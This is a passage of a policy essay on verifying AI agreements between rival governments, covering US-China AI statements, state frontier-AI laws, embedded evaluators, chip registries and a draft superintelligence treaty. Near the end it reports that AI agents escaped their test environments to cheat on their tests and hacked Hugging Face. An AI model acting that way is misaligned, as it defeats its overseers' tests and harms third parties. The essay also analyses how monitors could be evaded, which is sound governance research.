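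The other analysis, by Wan and colleagues, which found no oversight in nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements, also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need a rare political moment, when rivals are vulnerable to each other but trust each other enough to negotiate. Their categories are loose, however. They include SALT in the build-up of independent inspection, although the SALT agreements had no inspectors.

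Counting agreements by date of signature also misses monitoring added to older ones. At least 98 states brought additional protocols to their IAEA safeguards into force after 1999, which gave inspectors much wider access in a period when the count of new verified agreements is close to zero. Similarly, the 40 per cent figure shows that governments often sign agreements without any oversight, but not how many of those agreements later led to stronger monitoring, under the same treaty or a new one.

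### The missing measurement

Researchers would need a verification score for each agreement in each year to test whether weak starts lead to strong monitoring. A single score for the Biological Weapons Convention cannot show that its members added yearly reports in 1986 or that most of them failed to submit those reports for decades. With yearly scores, researchers could at least see how often monitoring increases after a weak start, how long that takes and how often monitoring shrinks.

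Even with yearly scores, a simple comparison of weak starts with strong ones would be misleading, because governments do not choose between them at random. They are more likely to settle for weak monitoring where good monitoring is hard. Imagine 100 proposed agreements, half on subjects that are easy to monitor and half on hard ones. Suppose that monitoring eventually becomes strong for 80 per cent of the easy subjects and 10 per cent of the hard ones, however governments start. Governments sign weakly verified agreements on 10 easy subjects and 40 hard ones, and hold out for strong monitoring on the rest. Monitoring would then become strong for 24 per cent of the subjects with weak starts and 66 per cent of the others, even though the choice of start had no effect.

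Of the 50 weak starts, 12 (24 per cent) end with strong monitoring, 8 of them easy cases and 4 hard. Of the 50 cases of holding out, 33 (66 per cent) end with strong monitoring, 32 of them easy and 1 hard. Weak starts do no harm in this example, but these totals make them appear very harmful.

The error grows if researchers study only signed treaties, because they miss the other 17 cases, in which governments held out and got nothing. Holding out then appears to succeed every time, in 33 cases out of 33. By contrast, weak first agreements would look more effective than they are if governments tended to sign them when relations were already improving, because researchers would credit the agreements with inspections that the better relations would have brought anyway.

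Researchers could reduce both errors by including failed proposals and comparing only subjects that are about equally hard to monitor. Some of the material already exists. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, the Uppsala group behind the database is also collecting data on negotiations and on how states carry out their agreements. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists a forthcoming chapter by two of the group's researchers, Magnus Öberg and Siri Jansson, on arms control verification since the nineteenth century. Someone would still have to score the monitoring of each weapon or activity year by year, including the years when governments were holding out and had no agreement.

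## What has happened to the first AI commitments

The first AI commitments date from 2023, so researchers can still follow them from the start, including the failed proposals that treaty databases tend to miss. Three years is short compared with the eleven Europe took to get from voluntary notices of military exercises to inspections. The United States and China have made each other a few promises but have announced no way of checking any of them. Over the same period, American states went from having no rules on frontier AI to requiring independent audits, while the federal government moved back and forth.

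### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, with one sentence on this point. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any use of these weapons. The Chinese account, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has almost the same sentence. Only the American account adds that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

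Neither account defines human control or provides a way to check it. Checking would be very hard because the evidence is inside each country's nuclear command system, which it guards more closely than almost anything else.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the statement with the usual argument for a weak start. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", he told reporters, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. The promise therefore required little of either side, and a hostile government could have made it as easily as a friendly one. The statement did mark some movement by China, which had recently declined to join a similar text at a meeting in Seoul, as a reporter pointed out.

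Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would carry the agreement forward. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not survive the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the talks instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. But the change of president may be enough to explain this, since a new administration can drop its predecessor's specialists as easily as its diplomats. The talks did not last long enough to produce the standing body that supporters of early agreements count on.

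### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The two governments started again under President Trump. When he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but the United States issued no matching statement. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed. He added that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry described that week's talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This description suggests that little remained of the Geneva round.

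After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments put the commitments in writing. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is worded almost identically but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". These texts go further than the Lima statement because they commit the two governments to meet again and to set up the channel. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, interprets the summit's emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

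Most of the other details come from officials' remarks. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention that subject. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

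Neither government has described a way to check the other's reports. If one keeps a dangerous laboratory incident secret, the other cannot show that it broke a promise, because the two governments have published no threshold for reporting. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

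Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that the two sides only need to recognise that both are vulnerable for the channel to work, and don't have to trust each other first. He wants them to agree on contacts and categories of incident, which would help clarify facts early in a crisis. Agreed categories would also be a first step towards monitoring, because outsiders sometimes learn of an incident whether or not a government reports it. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the two governments had a clear threshold for reporting, each could compare cases like this with what the other had reported.

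### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026).

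Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the second version, software could choose and attack individual targets by itself once a person had approved the operation.

The Shenzhen promise covers much more than the Lima one but has a weaker basis, because only the Lima one was published by both governments. Neither promise includes verification. The two countries also kept competing around the time of the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump opposed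 global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Talks can be useful even without verification. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, but that each side can learn from discussing its methods. American officials can't just take a Chinese official's word that China tests for some danger, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This is a weak kind of monitoring, and it works only if both governments send people who understand the technology.

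### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and did not have them at the end of 2025.

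Each party to the AI convention must report on its measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have an independent domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention required less at the start, and its members did not agree to exchange reports until 1986. But the AI convention has no international inspectors. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. A government could therefore report fully and still reveal little about frontier AI. The convention is also poor evidence of how rivals would treat each other, because China did not help to draft it.

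### From company promises to state laws

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would protect their models from theft and test them before release, partly with outside experts. Nine more companies joined over the next year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including many of the same ones, promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level.

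No official body had the job of checking these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score the 16 companies that had made them. The average score was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders could not tell.

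Three states have since passed laws on the largest developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the first two and the similar law in Illinois. The Illinois law is the first state law to require audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Step | Starts | What developers promise or must do | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
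| White House commitments | July 2023 | Test models before release and protect them from theft | No |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a safety framework | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
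| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Every year from 2028 |

The best evidence that the voluntary stage influenced the laws is in the text of SB 53. In its opening findings, legislators note that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law makes the practice compulsory. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what leading companies already did. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a model to copy, and companies that already had frameworks had less reason to object.

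Legislators did not need the Seoul frameworks to think of audits. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier California bill, SB 1047, before the Seoul summit, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have required annual independent audits from January 2026. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then wrote SB 53 without an audit requirement. Audits are now due to start in Illinois, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California.

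The voluntary stage probably shaped what the state laws require, but there is much less evidence that it caused states to pass them. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which would have increased the pressure for laws even if companies had promised nothing. A supporter of weak starts could say that SB 53 passed because it required less and that Illinois then built on it. A critic could say that voluntary frameworks made a law without audits look sufficient. Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, fits neither account especially well.

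### Commitments that became weaker

Federal oversight became stricter and then looser. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so that security agencies can test them for hacking ability.

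The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US government with the most expertise in testing frontier models, also depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Asia Society mentions reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations while the government put the new order into effect. The government may therefore learn more about new models while the public learns less.

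Companies have loosened promises too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with weaker conditions that depend partly on what its competitors do, but it also agreed to disclose more by publishing regular reports on risk. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

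The European Union postponed binding duties on AI shortly before they were due to begin. Under its AI Act, requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amendment moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Legislators had set the original dates before anyone had settled how companies would show that they complied. The same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

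### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest outside monitoring of AI companies so far has been voluntary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

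In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People working inside a company can learn things that an inspector at a data centre could not, such as what staff do with a model before its release. But the comparison with banks makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with a legal right to be there, whereas METR needs the company's permission. Redactions could also create the kind of false reassurance that inspectors gave about Iraq, because readers cannot tell whether the company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to hide a problem. Evaluators could reduce that risk by stating how much the company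 removed and on what subject.

Illinois passed its audit law in July, before either company announced its arrangement. Both companies knew that compulsory audits were coming, which may have made them more willing to let evaluators in. If so, the law encouraged voluntary monitoring, whereas supporters of a weak start usually expect voluntary monitoring to lead to law. We can't tell from either announcement which explanation is right. The arrangements will be easier to judge after an evaluator has tried to publish something damaging and the company has had to decide whether to renew the agreement.

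### Companies and states

Illinois can require an audit even if the company objects, because the company has no vote on the law and faces penalties if it ignores it. Companies can lobby, as they did against SB 1047, but when one governor vetoed audits, legislators in another state could still require them. A country, however, has to consent to inspection. If China or the United States refuses to admit the other's inspectors, no other legislature can overrule that decision.

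The state laws also do not cover much of what a rival government would worry about. They apply to companies, so they would not reveal a model that the US military had built in secret. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an auditor whom an American company hired under American law.

Domestic rules can still provide some of what international monitoring would need. Sheehan notes that China already requires companies to register models and submit them for testing, although its early rules were mainly about controlling information. American auditors and Chinese regulators are both gaining experience in examining AI developers, without any agreement between their governments. Chinese officials can also already read the safety frameworks that American companies publish under California law, but they can't check whether the companies follow them.

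## Which conditions would decide the outcome for AI

A weakly verified AI agreement could go wrong in two ways. A party might cheat and do serious damage while verification is still weak, or verification might never get stronger. Several conditions affect these risks, and they do not all favour the same choice.

### Whether late detection can undo a violation

An AI model is a file, so a government caught training one in breach of an agreement could delete it in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy, whereas a missile destroyed under the INF Treaty could not be recovered. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

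*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, notes that frontier models can reach terabytes in size, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. That helps a company guard against theft, but it does little against a government that copies its own model in its own building.

Inspectors who arrive late could still take away part of the gain. Running thousands of copies of a frontier model, for example as hackers or researchers, takes many chips, and inspectors can find and remove chips more easily than files. A hidden model would also soon be out of date if both countries kept developing AI. If the honest side had paused, however, the model could stay ahead for as long as the pause lasted, so late detection matters most under the most ambitious agreements.

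How fast monitors must react depends on how much computation the agreement allows in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than people until someone can make it safe. The middle column below gives the paper's estimates of how long a cluster would take to reach the limit, with cluster size measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The last column applies the same speeds to a limit a thousand times higher.

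| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Nearly 4 months |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 32 years |

The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors after the treaty's council calls for an inspection. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could almost reach the lower limit in that time, but would need three years to reach the higher one. A higher limit gives monitors more time, but it becomes less protective each year as developers learn to get better models from the same computation. Cheating by training a model just above the lower limit would bring little benefit, because many existing models already exceed that limit.

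Monitors also have to find the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of about 10,000 chips for detecting a site is based on a single analysis, and that they did not look closely at how a government might hide a site.

This is a reason not to start with a weakly verified limit on training. It is a much weaker reason not to start with incident reports or a chip count, because a government does not get a model it can keep just by breaking those agreements.

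### When to start counting chips

A hypothetical example shows how much an early baseline could be worth. Suppose there are ten million AI chips in the world, the number doubles every year for three years, and no chips are retired. Without a registry, 5 per cent of chips are unaccounted for. Once a registry exists, only 1 per cent of new chips escape it. At the end of the three years there are 80 million chips, and the number unaccounted for is

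registry now: 5% × 10 million + 1% × 70 million = 1.2 million

registry after three years: 5% × 80 million = 4 million.

Waiting leaves more than three times as many chips unaccounted for. The ratio would be larger if chips wore out. If the original ten million had all worn out by the end, the figures would be 0.7 million and 3.5 million. The assumption that 500,000 chips are missing at the start is plausible, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

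Even 1.2 million missing chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 14 minutes if they were in a single cluster. Each government would still need to know whether the other's missing chips were together in a secret data centre or scattered among thousands of small owners. A registry can't show that. It can only reduce the number of chips intelligence agencies have to look for.

An early announcement can also backfire. If two governments announce a registry now and promise inspections later, anyone planning to cheat has a reason to hide chips before the first count. In the example, the early registry keeps its advantage unless the announcement raises the hidden share of the first ten million chips from 5 to 33 per cent, or the share of later chips that escape from 1 to 5 per cent. Announcing now that counting will start in three years would be worse than either option, because owners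 would have three years to prepare and each extra percentage point they hid would add 800,000 chips to the hidden total.

The MIRI draft is designed to keep the warning short. Governments would use intelligence to locate large clusters before the treaty took effect. On the first day, officials would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 chips to stop anyone removing chips. They would register clusters of more than 1,000 chips by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to clusters of just over 16 chips, would take two years. Investigators could compare what owners declared with manufacturers' sales records. That would work best for chips from foreign suppliers, because a government planning to cheat could more easily tamper with the records of its own chipmakers.

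Some checks can start without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to confirm a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to respond to a trusted server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The paper recommends using export controls to test methods that could later support an AI agreement. The United States could begin this without Chinese consent, although China may be less willing to adopt a tool that the United States built to deny it chips.

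The arithmetic favours an early agreement to count chips, as long as counting starts almost as soon as the governments announce it.

### How much each side can afford to reveal

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

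New technology can reduce that gap or widen it. Suppose better analysis lets the rival check the agreement by seeing only 5. If the same analysis lets the rival learn more secrets from whatever it sees, the other state may be willing to show only 2, and the gap would grow from two points to three. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this argument about small satellites and AI, which can help states both check an agreement and spy.

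AI data centres can be detected from outside but are hard to inspect without exposing secrets. A large cluster's need for power, cooling and specialised chips helps monitors find it, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley explains that monitors checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work.

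Daley describes a possible loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. The other government is then less sure that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof. This requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. AI speeds up the loop because it can draw conclusions from data that look harmless. For example, a series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

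If Daley is right, better monitoring could lead to less access, the opposite of a ratchet. No AI agreement has yet tested this risk. The fear of leaks could also fade if inspectors visited for several years and nothing damaging got out.

Governments may be able to verify an AI agreement without showing each other sensitive data. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data. The other party sees only the result. Dong makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's CISS. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

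How well this works depends on how secret the computation is. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, some recent Nvidia chips already allow it for less sensitive work, at limited scale. The most sensitive work would need serious investment in data centre security. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a determined state. Such proofs also cover only the computers that take part, not undeclared clusters.

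This condition seems the most likely to keep monitoring weak, whatever the terms of the first agreement. Commercial data centres could open to monitoring fairly soon, but military ones might stay closed for decades.

### Who can strengthen the terms

The United States and China could each veto any change to an agreement between them, even though it would not have the many reluctant members in the voting model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

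The MIRI draft is meant to combine wide membership with few vetoes. Any country could join, but an executive council, initially only the United States and China, would make all amendments by consensus. Additional members would therefore add no vetoes, but they would also have little say, which might make countries reluctant to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes to attract them with access to the coalition's computing clusters, and to penalise countries that stay out, for example by banning imports of their AI services.

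Smaller changes would be easier to make. A technical body could revise definitions and monitoring methods unless the council vetoed the changes. If delay posed a security risk, the body could change the limits on computation or cluster size immediately, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council objected. A government that disliked a change would have to act to stop it, whereas under most treaties it could stop it by doing nothing. A weakly verified first agreement would benefit from a rule like this for its monitoring methods, which will need frequent revision.

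The draft presents requiring consensus for amendments as an advantage because it stops later governments from relaxing the terms under pressure. That makes sense for this treaty, which starts with strict limits and inspections. In an agreement that started with weak monitoring, the same rule would make the monitoring harder to improve.

Requiring consensus causes a more serious problem for inspections. The MIRI draft borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule, so the whole council must approve each inspection. The United States or China could therefore block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects, which they can combine with their own intelligence.

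Amendment rules would matter most for technical details. Flexible rules could keep a weak agreement up to date, but they could not get inspectors into a military data centre if the owner refused.

### Testing before there is a deal

Governments can test monitoring methods together before they agree on any limits. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the American and Soviet measurements at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988 as a precedent.

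AI needs this kind of preparation more than missiles did, because inspectors could count missiles but nobody can yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing. Daley wants each trial to measure what a monitoring method detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning, and he wants specialists to try to defeat the methods. If the two sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, opponents of a deal will find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time one comes close. A trusted panel could publish how uncertain the results were without revealing how to cheat.

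Some of this work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilot projects and test sites where specialists try to break the equipment. Amodo is a hardware firm and may profit if governments adopt such tools. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

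Testing is a reason to start work early, but not necessarily to sign an agreement early. An early agreement might still help, because chip security engineers may need official permission to show their work to foreign counterparts. A short agreement to run joint trials would give them that permission without suggesting that either side had accepted limits it could not check.

Past reforms were slow compared with the pace of AI. Compulsory inspections of military exercises took 11 years, the test-ban experts' work took two decades and the Additional Protocol took 26 years. If the number of chips kept doubling every year, as in the registry example, there would be about 2,000 times as many after 11 years. Growth may slow well before that, but a weak phase of even five years could outlast the technology the first agreement described. Most of the delay in past cases came before governments decided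 to let inspectors in. Preparing the inspections need not take as long. The INF inspections were ready in about six months, and Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort would be enough for data centres.

### A shock that creates demand

Monitoring of nuclear material improved after Iraq's secret programme came to light, and a serious AI incident might have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, lists alarming events from ten weeks of the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face hack, which AI agents carried out after breaking out of their test environments to cheat on their tests. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international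 coordination, the Institute for Progress reports. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

The two governments responded with a dialogue and an incident channel, but no inspections. Public concern may not be specific enough to lead to inspections. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. People have many reasons for wanting it to slow down, including jobs and electricity use. Politicians could address those concerns through domestic policy, without seeking inspections of Chinese data centres.

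The outcome would also depend on the kind of shock. An accident that frightened both governments could make each more willing to accept monitoring in return for monitoring the other. If one government caught the other cheating, it might leave the agreement, as the United States did after it confronted North Korea over uranium. China and the United States could also influence the response to their own violations, which Iraq could not do after its defeat. A first AI disaster might also be too severe for anyone to fix the rules afterwards.

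The opening could instead come from domestic politics. According to a New Books Network summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty created by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. That fits the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when a new leadership accepted inspections that its predecessors had refused.

As with nuclear safeguards, a weak first agreement could help officials use a shock to strengthen monitoring if the agreement had already produced records, trained staff and tested equipment. A bare promise, like the one the leaders reportedly made in Shenzhen, would give them much less to build on.

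### Whether the leader expects to stay ahead

A country that expects to win the race for good has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other but could continue them. He thinks this could appeal to both if each expected the race to continue and neither believed that a small lead would become permanent. If the leader did expect a permanent advantage, it would refuse the agreement even though the follower would welcome it, because warning its rival would put that advantage at risk.

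A simple calculation shows how the leader's choice depends on its expectations. Suppose that a lasting lead is worth 100 to it, that racing without securing one costs it 30, and that an agreement is worth 20. If *p* is the chance that the lead will last, the leader prefers to race when

100*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 20,

which means when *p* is above about 38 per cent. If better monitoring raised the value of the agreement to 40, the threshold would rise to about 54 per cent. Monitoring can therefore win over a leader who is in doubt, but it will not change the mind of one who is confident of winning.

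In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Some officials may think such a short lead is worth little, while others may think it could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Scher and colleagues believe both countries would lose a race to superintelligence, because neither could control the result. A leader who agreed would see little value in winning and have a strong reason to accept monitoring.

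A country confident of its lead in AI might sign a weak agreement because it would give up little and might calm the public. It would then have good reason to block stronger monitoring while its lead grew, but it would also have refused a stricter treaty at the outset.

### A staged plan and a joint research paper

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes six stages that could lead to the full treaty, presented as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and without dates. In the first stage, American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would begin tracking chips, declare some of what they found and start research on verification. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, notify each other before major training runs, and confidentially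 disclose the locations and capacities of data centres that ran their most consequential systems. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages concern solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

The Safe AI Forum published the second proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. It is a research agenda by twelve Chinese and Western authors. Its abstract describes turning goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and names three approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It also covers how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The abstract sets out no treaty terms or timetable. The table compares the staged plan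 with what the abstract describes.

| Condition | Staged plan | Joint paper's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection can undo the gain | Not met before stage four | Not discussed |
| Early baseline | Partly met from stage one | No chip count proposed |
| Access without exposing secrets | Assumed from stage two | Treated as a matter for research and testing |
| Power to strengthen terms | Met for technical rules in the final treaty | Not discussed |
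| Joint testing before a deal | Met in stage three | Main purpose |
| Demand for monitoring | Assumed | Assumes enough interest to support research |
| No expectation of a lasting lead | Assumed | Assumes some interest in shared safety commitments |

The staged plan's biggest gap is the time before the fourth stage, when governments would have to give notice of major training runs but could still carry them out. A country could lawfully train a model that the treaty would later forbid, and keep it, because the treaty restricts new training and leaves existing systems in use. The coming ban would give both countries a reason to hurry. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that the longer the world waits for the treaty, the harder it will be to prevent rogue research, because algorithms and hardware keep improving. That warning applies equally to a staged plan with no deadlines.

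Scher and colleagues expect each stage to reinforce the next, which is the ratchet argument. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the new incident channel already provide parts of the early stages in some form, but neither has yet led to disclosures about data centres, which would be the plan's first serious test of access. Because the first stage demands little, a government's cooperation in it would be weak evidence that it would accept the second. The plan also depends on political will that Scher and colleagues say did not exist in 2025.

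Shih and colleagues ask much less of governments. Their approach starts with research, so it would not commit anyone to weak terms that might be hard to change, and it could show whether proof-based methods ease the conflict over access. It would also leave both countries free to keep training larger models in the meantime. They acknowledge in their abstract that some of the methods are more mature than others and that further work will need public authorities and industry. Researchers can design a test on their own, but a realistic one needs a working data centre, which a company or government must agree to provide.
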